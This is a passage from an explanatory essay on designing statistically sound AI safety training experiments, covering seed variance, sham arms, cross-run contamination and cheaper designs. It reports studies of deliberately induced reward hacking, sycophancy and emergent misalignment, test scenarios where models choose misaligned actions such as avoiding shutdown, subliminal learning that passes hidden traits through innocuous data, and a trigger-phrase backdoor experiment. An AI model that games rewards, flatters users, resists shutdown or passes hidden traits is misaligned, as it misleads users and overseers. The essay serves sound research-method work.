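Sellam and colleagues used the method to test a treatment for gender bias. A coreference system decides which person a pronoun refers to, and it may rely on stereotypes, for instance by linking "she" to a nurse more readily than to a doctor. They tested this with sentences about 60 occupations. They measured bias as the correlation between the system's gender preference for each occupation and that occupation's gender balance in US employment statistics, so a lower correlation means less bias.

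Sellam and colleagues treated each of the 25 models by continuing its pretraining for 50,000 steps on text in which a program had randomly swapped gendered pronouns. They then trained five coreference systems on every treated and untreated model. Across pretraining seeds, the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 without the treatment and from 0.0 to 0.4 with it. A team comparing one untreated model with the treated version of a different model could easily have seen bias increase. But most treated models showed less bias than their own untreated versions. The average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001), while accuracy barely changed.

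This is good evidence that the treatment works on models from the BERT procedure. However, the experiment has no sham arm, because the untreated models didn't get 50,000 extra steps of ordinary text. Those steps add only 2.5% more training, but without a sham arm we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the swapped pronouns rather than the extra training.

Sellam and colleagues then asked whether using the altered text from the beginning would be better. They pretrained another 25 models on it from scratch and compared them with the 25 that had received it at the end. This comparison had to be unpaired. The models trained from scratch had a lower average correlation (0.192 compared with 0.256), but the p-value was 0.132.

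The result depended on which sources of uncertainty were counted. Resampling only the seeds, with the 60 occupations kept fixed, gave a p-value of 0.005, while resampling only the occupations gave 0.053. The first figure is the right one for a claim about those 60 occupations alone, but few people would want to claim so little. Even with 25 pretraining runs per arm, which is a lot, the test set was too small to settle the question.

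All 25 original models have the same architecture and were pretrained on the same text. They are a sample of what the BERT procedure could have produced, so they support claims about that procedure. They are much closer to a sample of one for claims about language models with other architectures or pretraining data.

### How much the pretraining seed matters

A newer experiment measures how much the pretraining seed alone can change the result of fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 models that differed only in their starting weights and data order. Each model was small, with six layers, a width of 128 and under two million weights. The pretraining text consisted of geometric statements about 5,175 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. It identified the cities only by code numbers and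 never gave their coordinates, so a model had to learn something like a map.

They then fine-tuned each model on a new task, which was to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test mixed the two groups. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle, which happens about 6% of the time by chance.

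Most models learned the training task well, with a median accuracy of 89% on new examples of the same kind. On the mixed examples, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. To separate the two sources of randomness, Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen pretrained models ten times each, using a different data order each time. The pretraining seed accounted for 73.6% of the variance in accuracy on the mixed examples. The standard deviation was 3.6 points between pretrained models and 2.1 points between fine-tuning runs of the same model. In a second set of seven pretrained models, the seed's share of the variance was 89.9%, but this figure is inflated because Yang and Park picked those seven to cover the whole range from bad to good.

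This is variance in the outcome, but the formula for a paired design needs variance in the treatment effect. The two are nearly the same here because every model performed at chance on the new task before fine-tuning, so its accuracy afterwards measures how much fine-tuning improved it. Ten fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model would therefore give a standard error of about 0.7 points, but the true standard error for a claim about the whole pretraining recipe is 3.7 points.

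Choosing pretrained models with the same loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its pretraining text, did not remove the problem in Yang and Park's experiments. The final losses of the 278 models were all within 5% of each other. Yang and Park also tried a stricter match. For 266 seeds, they fine-tuned from the checkpoint at which the loss on held-out text first came within 0.005 of 0.960. Accuracy on the mixed examples still ranged from 8% to 45%, and the ranking of the seeds was close to their ranking after full pretraining.

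Yang and Park's explanation is that models can predict the text equally well with different internal representations of the cities. When they fed the true coordinates into the models throughout training, average accuracy on the mixed examples rose from 17% to 90%. Feeding in coordinates shuffled between cities left it at 17%. In another test, they trained two poor models to copy a good model's internal representation of the cities, and accuracy after fine-tuning rose to about 28%. Training them to copy only its outputs didn't help. But these tests don't show which property of a representation matters. Simple measures of its geometry, such as how well one map fits both groups of cities, barely predicted accuracy after fine-tuning.

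These results show that the pretraining seed can matter a lot, but the models are tiny and the task is artificial. Yang and Park also fine-tuned ten pretraining runs each of two real language models, with 160 million and 410 million weights. They taught each model which cities invented people lived in and which country each city was in, then asked which country certain people lived in. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% for the smaller models and from 30% to 54% for the larger ones. Each model was fine-tuned only once for these figures, so some of the spread is variation between fine-tuning runs. However, two of the weaker large models, which scored 30% and 39%, still averaged only 28% and 37% over four fine-tuning runs.

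The pretrained models came from *PolyPythias*, by van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), whose own findings were more reassuring. They extended Pythia, an existing family of open language models, to ten pretraining seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds at each size, and they describe language modelling as largely stable. They found only two outliers among the 50 runs, both at the largest size. In both, the loss suddenly jumped during pretraining and performance dropped.

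The two experiments measure different things. Van der Wal and colleagues tested the pretrained models directly, mostly on average scores. Yang and Park fine-tuned theirs and then tested them on unfamiliar combinations. A pretraining seed can have little effect on a pretrained model's average scores but a large effect on how the model handles unfamiliar combinations after fine-tuning. Similarly, McCoy and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT models had similar scores on an ordinary test but different scores on sentences that swapped subject and object.

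Even where average scores in *PolyPythias* were stable across seeds, the models often gave different answers to individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between models with different seeds using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It settled at about 0.5. On four-choice questions with equally common answers, that corresponds to two models giving the same answer to about 62% of questions.

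Yang and Park fine-tuned all ten runs with 410 million weights, so the two outliers may also explain part of the wide range they found at that size. If so, some of the variation comes from occasional failed pretraining runs, which a developer would probably notice and discard.

Neither experiment tested a safety method, so neither gives a value of ω for honesty training. A team could measure ω with fairly little compute by fine-tuning a treated and a control run from each of the ten released 410-million-weight Pythia checkpoints. The team would then know how much the effect varies with the pretraining seed, at least for small models from one recipe. Differences between recipes would add further variation.

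### 108 models from seven starting points

Using models from different developers covers some of those differences. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, ran a large experiment of this kind. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) studies consistency training, a group of methods that train a model to give similar answers when the prompt or the sampling changes. These methods need few human labels, and developers often assume that they don't change a model's values.

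To test this assumption, Africa and Mani first fine-tuned open models to misbehave in one of four ways:

- reward hacking, where the model cheats to get a high score
- sycophancy, where it agrees with users who are wrong
- emergent misalignment, which they induced with risky financial advice
- reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews

For each of four bad behaviours, the researchers used five seeds on each of five base models with 7 to 20 billion weights, and one seed on each of two base models with 70 billion weights. This produced 100 + 8 = 108 misbehaving models. They then applied up to seven consistency methods to each model and measured the change in its bad behaviour.

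Consistency training reduced emergent misalignment in 72% of 160 results and reward hacking in 63% of 175, but it reduced sycophancy in only 25% of 174. It reduced the misleading pattern in 50% of results. Africa and Mani tested these percentages against 50% as if each result were an independent coin flip. The p-value for sycophancy was below one in ten billion.

The 174 sycophancy results are much less independent than that. They come from at most 27 sycophantic models, because Africa and Mani applied several methods to each. Those models come from seven base models, four of which are versions of Llama 3.1. Two of the four are "Instruct" versions, which Meta made by training the other two further. The remaining three base models are from the Gemma, Mistral and GPT-OSS families.

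If the seven base models are the units, a two-sided sign test can't give a p-value below 2/2⁷, or 0.016, even if sycophancy increased on all seven. If the four families are the units, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2⁴, or 0.125. The tendency towards more sycophancy may well be real, but the experiment tested it on far fewer than 108 starting points.

Related base models provide less information than unrelated ones because the training method's effects on them may be correlated. If ρ is the correlation between the effects on any two base models, the first term of the variance formula becomes ω²(1 + (P − 1)ρ)/P. In the honesty example with five base models and two runs per arm on each, a correlation of 0.5 raises the standard error from 3.2 points to 5.0. Estimating the standard error from the spread of the five differences would give only 2.6, because related models give similar results.

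Models that come from the same pretrained model can still respond differently to the same training. On Llama-3.1-8B, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points. On the Instruct version of the same model, the average change was −0.2 points. A team that tested only one of these models would have reported either a serious side effect or none. Africa and Mani think the Instruct version's extra training protected it. Another possibility is that it had less room to get worse, since the misbehaving models were already sycophantic 78% of the time on average, though the rate varied widely between them.

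The results for the 70-billion-weight models are much weaker evidence. Reward hacking increased in all ten results, by 23 points on average, although it had usually decreased in the smaller models. The ten results come from applying five methods to only two misbehaving models. One started from Llama-3.1-70B and the other from its Instruct version, so both go back to a single pretraining run. Africa and Mani call these results exploratory, and a reversal of the effect at larger scale is only one of several possible explanations.

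The experiment also has only one version of each misbehaviour. For example, all the sycophantic models learned sycophancy from about 20 problems on greatest common divisors. Repeating the experiment with more base models can't show whether consistency training would have the same effect on sycophancy learned from other data.

Despite these problems, the design controls for differences between base models by comparing each model with itself before and after training. It also includes a sham arm for four of the base models, in which the model trained on its own answers without selection for consistency. This training alone reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, so much of the apparent benefit of consistency training may come from a model training on its own text. Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points on average in the sham arm, while four of the five methods that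 produce new training answers raised it by 4 to 8 points.

### Subliminal learning

A shared base model can also lead to interference between runs. Training one copy doesn't change the others, so interference requires some channel between the runs, most likely text. Teams often use one model to write or filter training data for another, and in 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that such data can carry more than its visible content.

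*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic subliminal learning experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers, fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, and ask the student about its favourite animal. The student sometimes names cats far more often than it did before, although its fine-tuning data included neither the instruction nor any mention of cats.

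In the experiments by Cloud and colleagues, this worked when teacher and student shared a base model and failed when they did not. They proposed an explanation based on shared starting weights, which a simplified version makes clear. Let θ be the starting weights of both models, and let θ + v be the teacher's weights after a little training. On any prompt, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jv, where J is a matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. One training step that reduces the squared gap changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJv, where η is a small positive number. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, we take the inner product of that change with v:

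vᵀ(ηJᵀJv) = η‖Jv‖² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, and it usually moves at least partly towards it. This holds whatever the prompt is about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer applies. The argument fits the animal experiments only loosely, because the teacher's preference in those experiments comes from an instruction rather than a change in its weights.

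*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a case closer to ordinary practice. The teacher was a Qwen model that had learned to count letters in words with 97.6% accuracy. It wrote answers to 11,000 general instructions, and a student from the same base model was trained on those answers. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose by 16.8 points. When training changed only the attention layers in both models, it rose by 32.5 points, to 59.8%. A control student, trained with the same settings and seed on the base model's answers to the same prompts, didn't improve. A student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

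Later experiments gave different results about when the effect occurs. Nief and colleagues found that it depended heavily on the size of the adapter and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one set of tests, a Qwen student named wolves 50% of the time with the system prompt used in training but only 13% of the time with an empty one, compared with 9% before training. Africa and Mani originally planned to include subliminal learning as a fifth misbehaviour, but fewer than 20% of their 25 attempts produced a measurable preference. Their version used only 50 training examples, so this is weak evidence about the original experiment.

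*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that subliminal learning requires neither adapters nor a shared base model. The experiments used base models without post-training and varied the starting weights, data order, pretraining text, size and architecture. No single one of these had to be the same in teacher and student for subliminal learning to occur. This contradicts the argument in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), published two months earlier, that the two models must start from the same weights.

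A shared base model probably makes transfer easier without being strictly necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this. It treats a trait as a direction in a model's internal activity, and finds that adding this direction helps a model predict trait-influenced text most reliably when the direction and the text come from the same model. The benefit is weaker across model families, but it appeared between two related versions of OLMo 3.

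### How one arm can contaminate another

Suppose the team has a finished honesty-trained model write ordinary chats about cooking and travel for the sham arm of the honesty experiment. That model and the sham runs start from the same base model. If a quarter of the effect of honesty training passes to the sham runs through these chats, they will end at a deception rate of 27.5% instead of 30%. The treated runs still end at 20%, so the team measures an effect of 7.5 points instead of 10. The same thing can happen in the other direction if a sham-trained model helps to write the honesty data.

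Adding more runs or base models wouldn't correct this error, because it would affect every control run that used the chats. Reading the chats wouldn't reveal it, and removing every mention of honesty might not prevent it. Using a treated model to filter existing chats is probably less risky than using it to write new ones, but its choice of which chats to keep could still pass on some of its preferences.

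The simplest protection is to have the same model write all the training data for both arms before any treated run has finished. If that model is the untouched base model, its text can't carry anything from honesty training. A model from another family also works, provided it had no honesty training from the experiment. The team should record which checkpoint wrote or filtered each file, since a name like "latest" can refer to a treated model by the time somebody uses it.

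If a treated model has already written some of the control data, the team can estimate how much of the treatment leaked by adding a few control runs that use the same prompts with answers from the base model, as in *Beyond Owls*, and comparing the two kinds of control. With a standard deviation of 4 points between seeds, however, detecting a leak of 2.5 points with 80% power would take about 41 runs in each group, so rewriting the data and retraining the controls will usually be less work.

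## When only one or a few full runs are affordable

Some safety methods change pretraining, so each extra run costs as much as a new model. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested one such method in *Alignment Pretraining*. They suspected that language models misbehave partly because so much of their training text describes misbehaving AI systems. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, added 50 billion tokens of midtraining, and varied only the text about AI between arms. They did one run per arm, and each complete run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours and cost roughly $35,000.

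The baseline model trained on ordinary text. In two other arms, about 1% of the tokens came from synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems chose the aligned action in one arm's documents and the misaligned action in the other's. In a fourth arm, a filter removed most text about AI. Each test scenario had two options, one of them misaligned but useful to an AI with a goal such as avoiding shutdown. On the 2,671 scenarios that the synthetic documents covered, the baseline model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. The rate was 9% with aligned documents, 51% with misaligned ones and 31% with the filter.

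The error bars on these figures are only 1 or 2 points, but they are standard errors over eight prompt formats (four wordings, each with the two options in both orders). They measure how much a model's score varies with the format of the question and don't account for variation between pretraining runs.

Tice and colleagues say they lacked the resources for several seeds, and they cite evidence that language model training is surprisingly stable across seeds. Part of that evidence is *PolyPythias*, which mostly measured average benchmark scores, not choices like these. Tice and colleagues' own results also give some reason to doubt that stability. Their model trained on aligned documents throughout scored 55% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, while the baseline scored 66%, and they suggest that a different data order may have contributed to such drops. If data order can affect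 PIQA scores that much, it could also affect misalignment.

### How noisy the runs could be

Without repeated runs, nobody knows the standard deviation σ between runs of the same recipe. But we can work out how large σ would have to be before a result stopped being convincing, which is a form of sensitivity analysis. With one run per arm, the difference D between the arms has a standard error of σ√2. It exceeds two standard errors if

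σ < D/(2√2) ≈ D/2.83

For the main comparisons with the baseline, this gives:

| Change to the training text | Misaligned choices | Difference | σ must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned documents added | 45% → 9% | −36 points | 12.7 points |
| Text about AI filtered out | 45% → 31% | −14 points | 4.9 points |
| Misaligned documents added | 45% → 51% | +6 points | 2.1 points |
| Aligned documents added, after post-training | 34% → 9% | −25 points | 8.8 points |

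The benefit of the aligned documents is probably real. A standard deviation of 12.7 points would be unusually large, although fine-tuned BERT models varied more than that on sentences with subject and object swapped. A rate near zero also has little room to vary, so the treated arm is probably less noisy than the baseline. If the treated arm's standard deviation were only 2 points, the baseline's could be almost 18 before the difference fell below two standard errors. Tice and colleagues also got a similar result from a second pretraining run with a slightly different recipe. That model, pretrained on filtered text plus aligned documents, chose the misaligned option only 4% of the time.

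The evidence that misaligned documents do harm is much weaker. If σ were 4 points, as in the honesty example, a rise of 6 points would be about one standard error. The threshold of 2.1 points is too high because it ignores the noise from prompt formats. Including the reported standard errors of 2 and 1 points, treated as independent, lowers it to 1.4. On 1,503 other scenarios, which the documents didn't cover, the misaligned documents made no difference.

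The most direct way to estimate σ is to train the baseline again, but two more runs would cost about $70,000, and three runs in total would still give a very rough estimate. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a cheaper way to estimate it. They trained 20 models with a billion weights each, ten that differed in their starting weights and ten that differed in data order. They also calculated how much each benchmark score varied over the last few checkpoints of a single run. Benchmarks whose scores varied more across those checkpoints also varied more between starting weights (R² = 0.82) and between data orders (R² = 0.86).

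Most teams already save late checkpoints, so this requires only some extra testing. But a high correlation doesn't mean that the two standard deviations are equal, and Heineman and colleagues studied tests of capability, not of misalignment. The last checkpoints of one run also share almost all of their history, so testing them can't show whether another run would have turned out quite differently, as happened with the web agents that learned a skill on some seeds and failed on others. The check is more useful as a warning. If the deception rate moves by 5 points between neighbouring checkpoints, a 6-point difference between two runs is weak evidence that the training method had an effect.

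Repeating only the end of training is another inexpensive option. Tice and colleagues made some models by training the finished baseline on another billion tokens, half of them from the synthetic documents. If compute is proportional to the number of tokens, that stage takes about 36 GPU-hours, or $63. Ten repeats in each of two arms would cost less than $1,300, not counting post-training. The repeats would measure variation from this last stage but not from pretraining.

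### What each cheaper design assumes

König and colleagues argue that every way of saving compute in such experiments requires an assumption, which may be false and is sometimes impossible to test. They sort the possible problems into four types of validity, borrowed from the social sciences:

- **Statistical validity:** the estimate is reliable despite limited and noisy data.
- **Internal validity:** the estimate reflects a causal effect and not, for example, a difference that already existed between the groups.
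- **External validity:** the effect also holds for the recipe that the developer cares about.
- **Construct validity:** the treatment and outcome in the experiment are the ones in the research question.

The comparison by Tice and colleagues mainly has a problem with statistical validity. Cheaper designs allow more repetition, but the developer has to assume something else:

| Cheaper design | What the developer has to assume |
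|---|---|
| Smaller models | The effect is the same at full size, or changes predictably with size |
| Fine-tuning instead of pretraining | Both ways of adding the data have the same effect |
| Branching late from one checkpoint | Late training has the same effect as training throughout, and the checkpoint is typical |
| Comparing public models | Models with and without the treatment don't differ in other ways that matter |
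| Randomising within one run | Treating one item doesn't affect the outcomes of the others |

### Smaller models

If a team cuts both the number of weights and the number of tokens to a tenth, a run uses about a hundredth of the compute. The compute for one full run by Tice and colleagues would then cover about 100 small ones, enough for 50 in each arm. The standard error would fall from 1.41σ to 0.2σ. Random assignment would provide internal validity, but external validity would remain a problem.

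Developers can predict some of a large model's results very well from small models. König and colleagues cite a developer that accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion weights from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Predictions are less reliable when other parts of the training setup change, such as the mix of data, and impossible for abilities that appear only above a certain model size. For instance, testing honesty training on a small model that can't plan a deception won't show whether the training prevents deception in a larger one.

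An effect can also shrink as models grow. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) briefly continued the pretraining of three models on data that included about 1% simple mathematics problems. Accuracy on such problems rose by 45.4 points in the model with one billion weights, 18.2 in the seven-billion model and 7.6 in the 13-billion model. The larger models could already solve most of the problems, so they had less to gain. Honesty training might similarly have less effect on a large model that already rarely deceives anyone.

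A developer may only need to know which of two datasets is better, not how large the effect will be. Heineman and colleagues studied this with models pretrained on 25 different collections of text. For every pair of collections, they checked whether small models ranked the two in the same order as models with a billion weights. The share of pairs in the same order is called the decision accuracy:

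decision accuracy = (pairs ranked the same way at both sizes) / (all pairs)

Decision accuracy was higher on benchmarks where the small models' scores were far apart compared with the noise between late checkpoints. This signal-to-noise ratio explained 63% of the variation in accuracy between benchmarks, while neither the signal nor the noise predicted it well alone. A team can therefore calculate the ratio for its deception test before relying on small models. But a high ratio doesn't guarantee that the ranking will hold at an untested model size, and the largest models in this comparison had only a billion weights.

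The safest approach is to test the method on models of several small sizes, see whether the effect changes with size, and then check the prediction with at least one pair of larger runs. Even then, the effect also depends on the rest of the training process. When OpenAI tried the documents on a larger model with different post-training, the misaligned documents helped about as much as the aligned documents in most chat tests.

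### Fine-tuning and late branches

A team can also keep the full-sized model and change only how it applies the treatment. It might fine-tune a finished model on documents that would normally go into pretraining, or add them when it continues training from a late checkpoint. König and colleagues call these proxy treatments, and they put construct validity at risk. In privacy research, for example, fine-tuning experiments tend to overestimate how much private information a pretrained model would leak. Fine-tuning often repeats the same data several times, while pretraining may use it only once, and the effect of data seen early in pretraining has more time to fade.

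Tice and colleagues compared different times for adding their documents. In some arms, the documents appeared throughout training. In others, they appeared only during midtraining or only in the extra billion tokens afterwards. The results before and after identical post-training were:

| Documents | When the model saw them | Misaligned choices before post-training | Misaligned choices after post-training |
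|---|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 45% | 34% |
| Aligned | Throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Aligned | Midtraining only | 6% | 14% |
| Aligned | After midtraining | 1% | 9% |
| Misaligned | Throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Misaligned | Midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
| Misaligned | After midtraining | 74% | 43% |

The figures after post-training come from tests in which the prompt told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

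For the aligned documents, late training is a fairly good substitute for training on them throughout. All three versions lowered misalignment substantially, both before and after post-training. For the misaligned documents, late training had the opposite effect from training throughout, once the models had been through post-training. The model trained on them throughout ended up 13 points better than the baseline, while the models trained on them late ended up 8 or 9 points worse. A team that tested only late training would have concluded that misaligned documents do lasting harm.

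These figures come from one run per arm, so the reversal could partly be luck. The 21-point gap between the model that saw misaligned documents throughout and the one that saw them in midtraining exceeds two standard errors if σ is below 7.4 points. Tice and colleagues also report that the misalignment rate of the model that saw them throughout fell substantially during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents in its data hadn't changed. They found no obvious configuration error that would explain the drop.

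Late training remains attractive because it takes much less compute. Midtraining used 50 of the 550 billion tokens, so the compute for one full run would be enough for about ten midtraining runs. The AI company Anthropic used four training seeds in an experiment at a later stage of training. Its researchers trained models on the same example answers about cheese but gave different reasons for them, and the models generalised to different values. Late branches are the right design if the developer plans to add the treatment late, but a claim about models in general would need branches from several base models.

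### Comparing public models

A team with no budget for training can compare models that other developers have released. Some of these models are very large, which avoids the problem of size, but confounding threatens the comparison's internal validity. Release date, developer and training data may all affect both the deception rate and the decision to use honesty training.

Suppose ten public models fall into these groups:

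| Release year | Honesty training | Number of models | Average deception rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Yes | 1 | 34% |
| 2024 | No | 4 | 36% |
| 2025 | Yes | 4 | 24% |
| 2025 | No | 1 | 26% |

The models with honesty training average 26% and the others average 34%, a difference of 8 points. Among models from the same year, the difference is only 2 points. The other 6 points arise because newer models deceive less and are also more likely to have had honesty training. Even the 2-point difference might have another cause, since developers who chose to use honesty training may also filter their data more carefully.

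A team can adjust for such factors only if it knows them, and developers often keep their training data secret. Few large models are available to compare, and each developer may have released only one. Pooling models from many developers gives a larger sample, but the result is an average over recipes that may respond differently. König and colleagues point out that selection can also bias the comparison, because some developers test many private versions and publish the best one, which makes their recipes look better than they are.

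One partial remedy is to give every public model the same further training before comparing them. König and colleagues describe an experiment that did this with data relevant to the benchmark task, to tell whether older models lacked ability or only practice. But this comparison measures how well each model adapts to the task, which is a different question. Public models are most useful for deciding which methods deserve a proper experiment.

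### Randomising within a single run

For some questions, a single training run can contain a whole randomised experiment. The idea comes from privacy auditing. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, wanted to test differential privacy, a guarantee that one person's data have little effect on the result of training. In its simplest form, adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. Earlier tests trained hundreds of models, some with a particular example and some without it. Their method needs only one model:

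1. Choose a set of training examples, known as canaries.
2. Flip a fair coin for each canary to decide whether to include it in the training data.
3. Train one model on the included canaries and all the other data.
4. Score each canary, for instance by how well the model predicts it.
5. Guess that the canaries with the highest scores were in the data and those with the lowest scores were not. Make no guess about the rest.
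6. Compare the guesses with the coin flips.

If the simple guarantee holds, each guess has at most an e^ε/(e^ε + 1) chance of being correct, which is 73% for ε = 1. An auditor who gets 90 out of 100 guesses right therefore has strong evidence that the guarantee is false. When Steinke and colleagues audited an image classifier with a theoretical ε of at most 4, they showed with one run that the true value was at least 1.8.

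Randomly choosing which items to include in the training data can measure the effect of training on an item within a single run. Suppose a developer invents 1,000 facts and includes a random 500 of them in the pretraining data. The finished model answers questions about 40% of the included facts correctly and 2% of the others. Including a fact raises accuracy by 38 points, with a standard error of about 2.3 points if the outcomes are independent. Each fact received its own treatment, so counting the facts separately isn't pseudoreplication. But the standard error covers only this run, and a model trained with another seed might remember more or fewer facts overall.

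Bordt and Pawelczyk extended the idea from single items to whole experiments. They ran ten experiments at once while training a model with one billion weights on 210 billion tokens. Together, the experiments changed 1.8% of the data. One added texts about invented facts, such as the history of a Martian government. Another added the answers to benchmark questions, and a third taught the model to repeat its prompt whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They replicated five earlier results. For example, benchmark questions that appeared four times in the data raised the model's score on them by about one point, and those that appeared 144 times raised it by 19. Accuracy on 10,000 untouched questions was 55.15%, compared with 55.51% for a similar model trained without the experiments.

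This works only if the experiments don't affect each other, which is the no-interference part of the stable-unit assumption. Let Yᵢ^S be the outcome of experiment i when the run includes the set of experiments S. Bordt and Pawelczyk call the experiments independent if

Yᵢ^{i} and Yᵢ^({i} ∪ T) have the same distribution

for every i and every set T of other experiments.

They also developed a test for interference between experiments that takes little compute. They trained a saved checkpoint for 100 steps on data from one experiment and measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeated this for each experiment, then once with all the data together. They found no significant effect of one experiment on another. When they applied the same test to benchmarks, training on the answers to one set of science questions raised accuracy on a harder set by 6.2 points. The test can miss interactions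 that take longer than 100 steps to appear. It also didn't work for one of the ten experiments, which depended on keeping certain texts out of the data from the start.

### Why this fails for honesty

Randomly choosing which items to train on within a single run suits invented facts, because learning one fact teaches the model almost nothing about another. Honesty training, however, is meant to make the model honest in situations it wasn't trained on, and the weights that produce honest answers in one situation also affect its answers in others. If the method works, the model also becomes more honest in the untreated situations, so they are no longer a valid control group.

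Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, found that canaries interfere most when they are similar. They derive the reason exactly for least-squares regression, a simple model that fits a straight-line relationship. Let x₁ and x₂ be the inputs of two canaries, and let K be a matrix that summarises the inputs in the rest of the data. Including the first canary changes the error on the second by

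γ x₁ᵀK⁻¹x₂

where γ is a number that depends on the canaries and the fitted model. The change is zero if x₁ᵀK⁻¹x₂ = 0, which roughly means that the two inputs have nothing in common once the rest of the data is taken into account. Dagréou and colleagues therefore choose canaries that are as unrelated as possible. Honesty examples can't satisfy this condition, because what they have in common is exactly what the developer wants the model to learn.

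The experiment by Tice and colleagues shows how much a comparison within one run could miss. Their aligned documents covered one group of test scenarios but not the other. Compared with the baseline, misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% in the covered group and from 40% to 6% in the other. A team that used the uncovered scenarios as its control group would calculate

(9 − 45) − (6 − 40) = −36 + 34 = −2 points

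and would miss almost the entire effect. Tice and colleagues didn't assign scenarios to the groups at random, but random assignment wouldn't have solved this problem. The documents changed the model's behaviour in both groups, and only a second model could show that.

The −2 points measure only how much *more* the documents help on scenarios they cover than on others. A developer could use coin flips within a run to find out whether honesty training generalises beyond its examples. But a general disposition such as honesty has one outcome per model, so measuring how training affects it requires several models.

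### Altered copies of a company's real training process

Large AI companies could test their methods at full size by rerunning their real training process with deliberate changes. A proposal from 2026 describes four such experiments, none of which would produce a model for release:

- Remove all influence from earlier AI models, including text about how recent models behave, and keep only a simple core version of the alignment training.
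- Train normally, but never reward or penalise the reasoning that the model writes before its answer.
- Use every available signal to make the model as aligned as possible, including the tests that normally serve only to check it.
- Choose every uncertain setting so as to make worrying misalignment as likely as possible, without directly training the model to misbehave.

These experiments would avoid most of the problems with small models and substitute treatments. The last one could be especially informative. If a model stayed well behaved even though every choice favoured misalignment, that would be good evidence that the company's ordinary process has some margin of safety. If it became misaligned, the company would have to find out which choice was responsible, since the experiment changes many at once.

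Critics object most strongly to using every signal. A company that trains on all of its tests has none left to measure the result, and the model may have learned only to pass them. One reply is that the model would still be interesting to study, since nobody would deploy it, and that some signals would remain available because they are hard to train on. This seems reasonable for exploration, but the company would have to keep some tests out of training to estimate the effect on alignment. Critics have also asked whether the experiments would take too much money and staff time, especially if the company had to build many new training environments.

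The control is also a weak point, because a company would probably compare the altered model with its released one, which may be the best of several attempts. If a fresh run of the ordinary recipe would behave worse than the released model, this comparison would make the alteration look more harmful than it is. With one run on each side, the difference would also have to exceed 2.83σ to be more than two standard errors.

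### Choosing a design

The best design depends on the question as well as the budget:

| Question | What the team can afford | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|
| Does a post-training stage change behaviour? | Many runs of that stage | Several treated and sham runs, from several base models if the claim is general |
| Does adding data late in training help? | Many late branches | Treated and sham branches with several seeds each |
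| Does adding data throughout pretraining help? | Two or three full runs | Many small runs, then one full-sized pair as a check |
| Which of several pretraining changes is best? | One full run per change, and a few more | One run per change and at least two control runs |
| Does the model memorise particular facts or texts? | One full run | A coin flip for each item within the run |
| Which methods are worth testing? | No training | Public models, matched by developer and date where possible |

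When several treated arms share one control run, an extra control run is often the best use of spare money, because a control run that scores badly by chance makes every treatment look better than it is. With one treated run per arm and c control runs, the standard error of each comparison is σ√(1 + 1/c), so a second control run reduces it from 1.41σ to 1.22σ. The second control run also gives the team a first, very rough estimate of σ.

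Suppose a developer can afford the equivalent of three full runs and wants to know whether including honesty documents throughout pretraining reduces deception. One full-sized run with the documents and one without would be a poor test on their own. With a σ of 4 points, the difference between them has to be more than 11.3 points to exceed two standard errors. If the true effect is −10 points, the difference will be that large only about 41% of the time.

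The developer could instead train 20 small models in each arm, at a tenth of the size and a tenth of the tokens, using 0.4 of a full run's compute in total. The full-sized pair would use two more full runs, and the rest would cover about six repeats of midtraining to see how much the last stage varies. If σ is 4 points at both sizes, the standard error of the difference between arms is 1.3 points for the small models and 5.7 points for the full-sized pair.

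If the estimated effect is −10 points in the small models and −8 in the full-sized pair, the results agree, and the developer has reasonable grounds to expect a benefit at full size. If the estimate from the pair is +3 instead, the two estimates differ by 13 points, or 2.2 standard errors. The developer should then doubt that the small-model result holds at full size, and spend any further money on a second full-sized pair.

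## Checking that the score reflects the behaviour

Random assignment gives an unbiased estimate of how training affects the score. In the honesty example, a well-run experiment can show that training lowers the deception score by 10 points, but not whether the score fell because the model became more honest or for some other reason.

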